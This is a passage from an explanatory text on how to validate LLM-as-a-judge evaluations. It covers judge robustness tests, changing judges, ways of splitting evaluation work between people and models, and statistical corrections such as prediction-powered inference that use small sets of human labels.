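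The *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) is a free tool that generates edits like these automatically and lets people accept, correct or reject each one. Dev and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged over the four models. Judges score the essays from 1 to 6, and on the other two benchmarks they mostly give a yes or no about harmful content.

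| Change to the text | Student essays (PERSUADE) | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | – | 63% | 50% |
| Spacing and indentation only (average of three tests) | 43% | 56% | 78% |
| Paraphrased | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Made longer with the same content | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| No change, judged again | 38% | 68% | 83% |

Dev and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do. On FORTRESS, wording changes disrupted the judges more. On the essays, the judges scored 43% after layout changes but did no better on unchanged text, so that score is no evidence that layout affected them. Each test also used only about ten texts, so one text could move a judge's score by 10 points. A developer who uses the tool should run many more texts and compare the judge's verdict on each edited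 text with its verdict on the original.

On FORTRESS, the judges did worst on texts rewritten to reverse the correct verdict. They got half of these right, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. On a fourth benchmark, which covers AI agents carrying out tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11 of 16 records with an added violation, while the other three judges each recognised 14.

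The simplest test is to show a judge two identical answers, which it should always call a tie. Usami and colleagues did this, and also showed judges a better and a worse answer to the same question. With both a neutral and a strict prompt, two Qwen models called all 102 identical pairs ties. They chose the better answer in 82% and 87% of the other pairs with the neutral prompt, but in only 59% and 79% with the strict one, so a judge can evidently recognize identical answers and still miss real differences.

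### Checking again when the judge changes

A new judge can change a system's scores even if the system's outputs stay the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had eight judges evaluate the same responses from four datasets. The judges were four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

Upgrading the judge rarely helped. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Both were between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the larger model raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM's test, the largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). No judge was best on every dataset, even when the researchers added two models from other companies, so a developer can't use a single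 leaderboard to choose one.

The better judges were also less biased, but MiniMax M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two answers swapped places. Asking one judge repeatedly and taking the majority vote hardly helped, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A judge's room for improvement depends on how well people agree with each other. On PandaLM's test, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753, compared with 0.920 for people. On a set of technical questions from *Judge's Verdict*, the best judge had 0.620, already above the 0.562 for people. Those ratings may be too inconsistent to show whether a newer judge is better.

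A developer who replaces a judge should run the new one on the texts people have already rated and use it to rescore some of the older outputs. Otherwise, a change in the scores could come from either the system or the judge.

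## Dividing the work between people and models

A model judge that can't replace human raters may still save them work. People can correct its draft evaluations, take over the cases where its confidence is low, write the criteria with it, or use its criticism to reach their own verdicts. Some arrangements save much more time than others, and some may change how people judge.

### People revise the model's draft

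In a method called CoEval, a model proposes criteria for a task and people edit the list. The model then scores each text on each criterion and explains its scores. People accept or change the scores and explanations before settling on an overall score. For Harwick summary C, the model might draft a 4 for consistency because the summary gets the bridge, the date and the rust right. A reviewer who notices that "six weeks" is wrong would lower the score to 2.

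In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5. Three researchers reviewed the criteria the model proposed. They kept 57% unchanged for answers written for a five-year-old and 55% for short stories, but only 25% for maths problems and 16% for a mixed set of 252 everyday tasks. They deleted most of the rest as unnecessary. The model also occasionally left out an essential criterion. For a request to describe a film genre briefly, it proposed creativity and tone but not conciseness.

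Five people scored the texts without the model's help, as a standard for comparison. The table shows Pearson correlations with their ratings.

| Texts and criterion | Model alone | Model's draft, revised by people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, overall | 0.407 | 0.412 |
| Answers, engagement | 0.499 | 0.429 |
| Answers, use of analogies | 0.261 | 0.396 |
| Stories, overall | 0.282 | 0.427 |
| Stories, length | 0.118 | 0.800 |
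| Maths solutions, overall | −0.016 | 0.669 |

Revision helped most where the model failed at something people could easily check. GPT-3.5 gave nearly every maths solution full marks, whether or not it was correct, and was poor at judging whether a story had the required length. A few lines of code could check length more easily than a person or a model. Revision added almost nothing to the overall scores for answers. Current models are far better at school maths, so the largest gain in the table would probably be much smaller today.

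The saving depends on how much of the time and money goes into scoring. Li and colleagues paid $700 for one qualified evaluator to score 200 texts, and it took over three weeks to recruit and test people and collect the results. A model's draft can speed up the scoring but not the recruitment. Recruitment matters less where the reviewers are already in place. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a university course in which a model assessed the assignments and the teaching team finalised the results.

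### The pull of the model's score

According to *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), people revised about 20% of CoEval's scores. The rate could be this low because most of the scores were right, or because reviewers accepted scores they wouldn't have given themselves. They may have done so because of *anchoring*, the tendency for a person's judgement to move towards a number they have already seen.

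Li and colleagues examined drafts by the model that conflicted with the majority of the unassisted raters. For the answers, reviewers changed 26 of 47 such drafts, and 20 of the changes matched the majority. For the stories, they changed only 5 of 35. Li and colleagues conclude that people mostly followed their own preferences, but the story results hardly fit that conclusion. The samples are small, though, and the reviewers may sometimes have had good reason to side with the model.

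A second comparison gives a different result. If the drafts had no influence, assisted raters should agree with unassisted raters as much as unassisted raters agree with each other. On the answers, they agreed less, with an average correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.40. On the stories, the averages were 0.43 and 0.45, so the drafts had little effect by this measure. The evidence suggests some anchoring but does not show how strong it is.

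Drafts also raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among raters, from 0.64 to 0.71. Li and colleagues attribute this to fewer eccentric ratings, but raters who all start from the same draft will tend to agree even if the draft is wrong, so ratings used to check a judge should come from people who haven't seen its scores.

Model judges can be anchored too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares the scores a judge gives a text with no history, with a note that the text is a revision, and with both that note and a low earlier score. This separates the effect of the earlier score from the effect of calling the text a revision. A developer could run the same experiment on human reviewers, or add a few deliberately wrong scores to the drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. Asking reviewers for their own score before they see the draft would prevent anchoring,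 but it would lose most of the time the draft saves.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

People save more time if they never see the easy cases. HMCEval, a 2021 system that predates current models, decides whether a person or the model evaluates each text by optimising the assignment over the whole collection, weighing the model's confidence against the effort a person would need. Gao and colleagues include it among methods that share the work between people and models. HMCEval achieved a reported 99% accuracy with half the human effort. If human verdicts count as correct, the model must have been right on about 98% of its half, which is possible only on a task with many easy cases.

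Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, start from the level of agreement with people that the evaluator wants. Their method applies to comparisons between two texts:

1. People choose the better text in a few hundred pairs. Most of the experiments used 500.
2. The judge compares the same pairs, and the evaluator records its verdicts and its confidence in each.
3. The evaluator sets a very high confidence threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, the evaluator calculates how high the true rate of disagreement with people could plausibly be among the verdicts that pass.
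4. The evaluator stops before this upper limit exceeds the acceptable rate, $\alpha$.
5. On new pairs, the evaluator accepts verdicts that reach the threshold and passes on the rest.

If $n$ verdicts pass the threshold and $k$ of them disagree with people, the upper limit is

$$R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the highest disagreement rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements would occur with probability at least $\delta$. Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1, so the method should meet its target at least 90% of the time.

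Suppose the evaluator wants at least 85% agreement, so $\alpha$ is 0.15. At a threshold of 0.80, 300 verdicts pass and 36 of them (12%) disagree with people. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is 14.8%, which is below 15%. At 0.78, 320 pass and 42 (13.1%) disagree. The upper limit is 15.9%, so the threshold stays at 0.80 even though the observed rate is below 15%. Relying on the observed rate alone is risky. When Jung and colleagues set GPT-4's threshold this way, it met the target in only 54% of 1,000 random splits of the data, compared with 91% for their full method.

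The method also needs a good measure of confidence, because a judge's confidence tends to be higher than its rate of agreement with people. Jung and colleagues prompt the model several times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and average the probabilities. On one dataset, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 21.7 to 9.5 percentage points.

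The table applies their results on Chatbot Arena to 1,000 pairs. The system tries two cheaper models before GPT-4. The last column assumes that people decide the remaining pairs and that their verdicts count as correct.

| Method | Accepted | Passed on | Accepted verdicts that match people | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 1,000 | 0 | 778 | 778 |
| Target of 80% | 776 | 224 | 622 | 846 |
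| Target of 85% | 632 | 368 | 542 | 910 |

With the 85% target, people judge 368 of the 1,000 pairs. But they must also label the first 500, so the total is 868, only 132 fewer than if they judged every pair. For 10,000 pairs, the total would be 4,180. At the $3.50 per text that Li and colleagues paid, those judgments would cost about $14,600, compared with $35,000 for having people judge every pair.

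The totals in the last column are optimistic, because the pairs passed on to people are also harder for them to judge. In a test with a 90% target, an average of 82% of raters sided with the majority on these pairs, compared with 90% on the accepted ones. One person's verdict is therefore less reliable on the pairs passed on, and some may need several raters.

The guaranteed agreement is also only an average, so agreement could be much lower on one kind of text. The calculation also assumes that new pairs resemble the labelled ones. The method met its target in over 90% of runs when the new answers came from models missing from the labelled set, but a change of task could be a bigger problem.

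*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) presents a method for deciding when to ask people that accounts for anchoring. The method predicts how people's answers will depend on what the system shows them, and it can adjust to a new cost of asking without retraining. The paper deals with decisions in general rather than text evaluation, and two of its experiments rely partly on simulated people.

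### Writing the criteria together

People can also contribute before the judging starts, by deciding what the judge should look for. For *EvalLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight people who write prompts for applications. After each change to a prompt, the interviewees usually read the outputs for only one to three inputs, because reading more was too tiring. In their tool, the user describes criteria in plain language, and a model compares the outputs of two prompts on each criterion. The model also suggests improvements to the criteria, such as splitting "engaging" into "simple" and "creative".

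Twelve people used the tool for two writing tasks of 35 minutes each, one with the model's help and one without. On average, with help they evaluated 20.4 outputs compared with 10.1, tried 5.0 versions of the prompt compared with 8.4, and rated their criteria as clearer (6.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9). The abstract reports 59% fewer revisions, but 5.0 is 59% of 8.4, so the reduction is 41%. Because the model did the evaluating, participants may not have read every output closely. They were about equally satisfied with their final prompts with and without help, and no outside raters assessed the prompts, so it is unclear whether the help improved them.

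Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, also use people's grades to choose between versions of a check. In their tool, EvalGen, a model proposes criteria and the user edits them. The model then writes several checks for each criterion, either as code or as prompts for a judge. Meanwhile, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check that best matches these marks. It measures *coverage*, the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the *false failure rate*, the share of good outputs that they fail. If a user marks 6 Harwick summaries as bad and 10 as good, and a check fails 4 of the bad ones and 1 of the good ones, its coverage is 67% and its false failure rate is 10%.

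Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, which writes its checks without a person choosing the criteria.

| Outputs | Method | Checks | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical | SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| Product descriptions | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
| Product descriptions | SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |

EvalGen did as well as SPADE or better with fewer checks, and it used only 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE used all 84 or 100. But the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, so ordinary users might do worse. The medical checks missed two-thirds of the bad outputs and the product checks rejected 39% of the good descriptions, so neither set is good enough to run unattended.

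Nine practitioners then tried EvalGen on a task in which a model picks out well-known people and things from tweets. Many changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. One of these two also gave some outputs a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before seeing outputs.

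The same could happen with the Harwick summaries. A developer might plan to fail only false statements, then read summary B and decide that "the supports have rusted" is too vague to pass. The developer would then need to regrade any similar summaries they had already passed.

Drift in the criteria can also lower the standard. The two practitioners who relaxed the rule on proper nouns moved it closer to what the model was already producing. Developers should therefore record why a criterion changed, regrade the earlier outputs, and test the finished judge on texts that were not used in the revisions.

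Later tools also allow for changing criteria. *EvalAssist* (2025) lets users refine a criterion on test cases before applying it to a larger dataset. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues (2025) note that users struggle to put their criteria into words and that their preferences evolve.

### The model criticises and people decide

People can judge a text while a model only points out possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries that cover one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Reviewers looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Half of the reviews came with up to eight critiques from the model, which the reviewer could use, edit or ignore.

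Reviewers who saw critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without them, and took only slightly longer. On the model's own summaries, the critiques raised the share of cases in which reviewers found something to criticise from 54% to 78%, and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques to be valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted reviewers. But assisted reviewers made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones. The implied number of invalid criticisms per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96. An evaluator who rejects a text after a single criticism would therefore reject more good texts as well as more bad ones. Some of the invalid criticisms probably came straight from the model, since reviewers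 edited only 15% of the model's critiques that they used.

Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can detect a flawed summary without being able to explain the flaw. A low score is therefore a reason to look closely at a text even if the model's critique is unconvincing.

### When sharing the work helps

A person and a model working together can outperform either one alone only if each catches mistakes the other misses and the person can tell who is right. Two studies each meet part of this condition. People corrected errors in maths solutions that GPT-3.5 had overlooked, and Saunders and colleagues' model pointed out hidden flaws that people had overlooked. But neither study shows that the combination outperformed both the person and the model. Li and colleagues used unassisted human ratings as their standard,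 so assisted raters could not score better than unassisted ones. Saunders and colleagues compared people with and without critiques, but did not compare them with the model working alone.

A model can now locate translation errors about as well as an expert, so a reviewer who deleted every marked error they disagreed with could easily make the model's list worse. But the expert in Popov and colleagues' test was still better at choosing between two translations, so it may make sense to have the model find the errors and people check their severity.

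A developer can test an arrangement on about 100 texts by comparing the model alone, people alone, and people with the model's help. The assisted and unassisted groups should be different people, since nobody can ignore a draft they have already seen. A third group should agree on the correct verdicts without seeing any of the results. Timing the first two groups shows whether the help saves work. If assisted reviewers are faster but repeat the model's mistakes, they may be saving time by checking less.

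## Correcting a judge's average with a small set of human labels

Sometimes a developer only needs an average, such as the share of a system's summaries that are consistent with their sources. People can then label a few hundred outputs and use those labels to correct the judge's average, instead of reviewing every verdict.

Judging more texts reduces only random error, so the judge's average still needs correcting. If a judge passes 70% of 10,000 summaries, the usual 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time) runs from 69.1% to 70.9%. This interval is for the share of summaries that the judge would pass. If the judge is lenient, people might pass far fewer.

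### Pass or fail verdicts

Suppose the judge passes 95% of the texts that people call good and fails 60% of those they call bad. Call these rates $q_1$ and $q_0$. If $\theta$ is the true share of good texts, the judge's pass rate $p$ is made up of good texts it rightly passes and bad texts it wrongly passes:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.70+0.60-1}{0.60+0.95-1} = \frac{0.30}{0.55} \approx 54.5\%$$

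To check this, suppose 5,455 of the 10,000 summaries are good. The judge passes about 5,182 of them and 1,818 of the 4,545 bad ones, for a total of 7,000.

The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is a measure of how much the judge's pass rate changes when the true pass rate changes. With a $J$ of 0.55, a true improvement of 10 points raises the judged pass rate by only 5.5 points.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. People have to label some texts to measure $q_1$ and $q_0$, so these rates are uncertain too. If the judge evaluates $n$ texts and people have labelled $m_1$ good texts and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

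$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Suppose people labelled a random 200 of the summaries and found about 109 good and 91 bad. The interval is then 54.5% ± 9.4 points, about ten times as wide as the judge's own. Almost all of the width comes from the second and third terms, so judging another 100,000 summaries would barely narrow it. A weaker judge widens the interval, because the variance grows with $1/J^2$.

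In this example the judge makes the estimate less precise, since the same 200 labels alone would give an interval of ± 6.9 points. Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged texts and many labels. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad texts must be right at least 85% of the time on both. At 90%, it helps only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met these conditions, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met them on AlpacaEval.

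The correction does poorly here because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the labelled texts are a random sample, they also give a direct estimate of the share of good texts, and a better method would use that estimate too.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general statistical method of the same name, which works for scores as well as pass or fail verdicts. The evaluator takes the judge's average over all the texts, then adds the average human score minus the average judge score on the labelled ones. Suppose a judge gives 10,000 summaries an average of 4.1. On 200 labelled summaries, people give an average of 3.6 and the judge gives 4.0. The judge's scores are 0.4 too high on average, so the corrected estimate is $4.1 + (3.6 - 4.0) = 3.7$.

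The same sum can start from the human average. The judge scored the labelled summaries 0.1 lower than the whole collection, so the sample was probably a little worse than average, and the estimate rises from 3.6 to 3.7. How much of that 0.1 to add should depend on how good the judge is. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{h}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

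Here $\bar{h}$ is an average of human scores and $\bar{g}$ is an average of judge scores. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human scores. When the judge has scored very many texts, the best weight is the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge scores. If the two sets of scores have the same variance, this weight equals their Pearson correlation. The estimate would be 3.68 for a judge with a correlation of 0.8 and 3.64 for one with a correlation of 0.4.

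When the judge's scores and the human scores are equally spread and the weight is 1, a judge whose correlation with people is below 0.5 makes the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. The best weight prevents this loss of precision even with a poor judge, at least when there are enough labels to estimate the weight well.

### What a more accurate judge is worth

With the best weight and very many judged texts, the variance of the estimate is

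$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the human scores, $n$ is now the number of labelled texts and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between human and judge scores on individual texts. Dividing $n$ by $1-\rho^2$ gives the number of labels that would be equally precise without a judge.

| Correlation with people | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
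| 0.4 | 238 |
| 0.6 | 313 |
| 0.8 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.4, which is typical for fluency or coherence, therefore saves very few human labels. With 10,000 judged texts instead of an unlimited number, the 556 falls to about 537.

The formula also applies to pass or fail verdicts. The lenient judge above has a correlation of 0.60 with people, and its intervals with 200 random labels would be:

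| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Correction from the judge's error rates | ± 9.4 points |
| Human labels alone | ± 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | ± 6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ± 5.6 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the order of the two corrections holds generally for pass or fail verdicts when the labels are a random sample. They also tried both corrections on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 41 to 49 labels per pair of models. With the error-rate correction, the 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. With the tuned weight, they were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But the usual formula gives a width of about 0.25 for the human votes alone, so the judges apparently saved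 no labels. The judges were weak on this task, with a $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, and fewer than 50 labels may be too few to set the weight well.

Disagreement between human raters also limits the savings. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used essentially the same method with older metrics such as ROUGE and saved only 7% to 13% of the cost of human evaluation, partly because of the metrics and partly because of the ratings. When people rated the overall quality of summaries, their ratings of the same summary varied as much as the underlying quality varied between summaries. With that much disagreement, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average human rating could only halve the number of labels. Asking people to edit the summaries, and measuring how much they changed the text, reduced the variation between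 raters to about a third. Improving the instructions for raters may therefore save more than improving the judge.

Using a single weight assumes that each extra point from the judge corresponds to the same increase in the human score. Suppose people give an average of 1.8 to texts the judge scores 3, 3.9 to those it scores 4, and 4.6 to those it scores 5. The human average then rises by 2.1 points between judge scores of 3 and 4, but by only 0.7 between 4 and 5. Chen and colleagues *calibrate* the judge's scores by replacing each one with the average human score for texts that received it, and then correct any remaining error as before. In their simulations, this gave the narrowest intervals when the relation between human and judge scores was curved. However, it needs enough human labels at every judge score.

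### Which texts the labels come from

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled texts to be a random sample of the whole collection. Labels from a review queue don't qualify if people saw only the cases the judge was uncertain about, because the judge's errors on those cases won't be typical.

Suppose 80% of the labelled texts are good, although the true share is 54.5%. The lenient judge would pass 84% of the labelled texts and so look only 4 points too generous. Subtracting 4 points from the judge's 70% gives 66%, far above the truth. The error-rate correction would still give 54.5%, because it measures the judge separately on good and bad texts. Lee and colleagues prefer it because developers often collect labels once and then evaluate new systems of different quality.

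But that correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from one collection to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can fail badly when they don't. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers ($J$ of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38), and its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind (interval 19.4 to 49.3). Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points (interval 5.9 to 23.7).

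A shared correction can mislead even when the judge's error rates look similar across systems. On maths questions, the difference in $J$ between the two models could have been due to chance, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Developers comparing systems should therefore label a random sample of each system's output. Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's error rates, the number of labels, whether the systems shared them, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers.

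A judge's error rates can also vary within one system's output, for example between short and long texts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs.

### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Their result applies to pass or fail verdicts under these conditions:

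- The labelled texts are a random sample.
- The correction is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average.
- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the texts, but on no larger a share than the model's true pass rate.

For example, suppose people would pass 900 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of them. A judge that passes everything agrees this often but saves no labels. The best possible judge with 100 errors would catch all 100 bad answers and wrongly fail 100 good ones. Its squared correlation with people's labels is 0.44, so 200 labels would be worth 360 without the judge. Whatever the pass rate, a judge that agrees with people only as often as one that passes everything can't have a squared correlation above 0.5, so the labels can't be worth more than twice their number.

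By the third condition, if people would pass 95% of a system's summaries, a judge has to agree with them on more than 95% before it can save over half of the labels. Agreement above the pass rate does not guarantee that saving. The lenient judge agrees with people on 79% of summaries, well above the true pass rate of 54.5%, yet it makes 200 labels worth only about 311.

Dorner and colleagues estimated the largest possible reduction in human labels on MMLU and MT-Bench. It stayed below the factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the reduction somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

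The limit allows larger savings where judging is easier than writing. For instance, if the judge makes half as many errors as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Judging may well be easier when it means checking a summary for one kind of factual error, or when there are enough labels to train a specialised judge.

### Choosing which texts to label

The judge's scores can also guide the choice of texts to label. The simplest way is to group the texts by judge score and have people label the same share of each group, chosen at random. If the judge gave 6,000 summaries a high score, 3,000 a middling one and 1,000 a low one, people would label 120, 60 and 20 of them. The estimate is the ordinary average of the 200 human scores. It is more precise than the average from a purely random sample, which could by chance contain too many texts that the judge scored highly.

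In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) divided each collection into ten groups by score and labelled a quarter of the items. Adding the best fixed prediction-powered correction then reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

Labelling a larger share of some groups can help more, but it is riskier, and the estimate then has to weight each group by its true size. People's scores may vary widely in a group where the judge is confident, and giving that group few labels increases the error. Liu and colleagues also tested a two-stage method, which uses a first batch of labels to find the groups where human scores vary most, then gives those groups most of the remaining labels. A cautious version reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, compared with choosing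 the shares from the judge's scores alone, but it helped in only one of eight tests on human preferences. Its 95% intervals were also too narrow, containing the true value only 88% to 94% of the time for the question-answering systems.

According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), the value of such targeting depends on how large the judge's errors are, how much the human scores vary, and how unevenly the errors are spread over the texts. Targeting helps little if the judge is equally unreliable on every text. A developer with several judges can also divide the budget among them. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates the best division, which shifts from cheap judges to more expensive and accurate ones as the budget grows.

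A developer who wants to measure how well the judge agrees with people, rather than how good the system is, can choose the texts to label in a different way. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models as stand-ins for the human raters. It draws 20 random subsets of the texts and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full collection. People then label only that subset. Over 15 datasets, this reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% compared with a single random subset, which is equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer labels. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average, and the method works only if the other models' scores vary from text to text in much the same way as people's.
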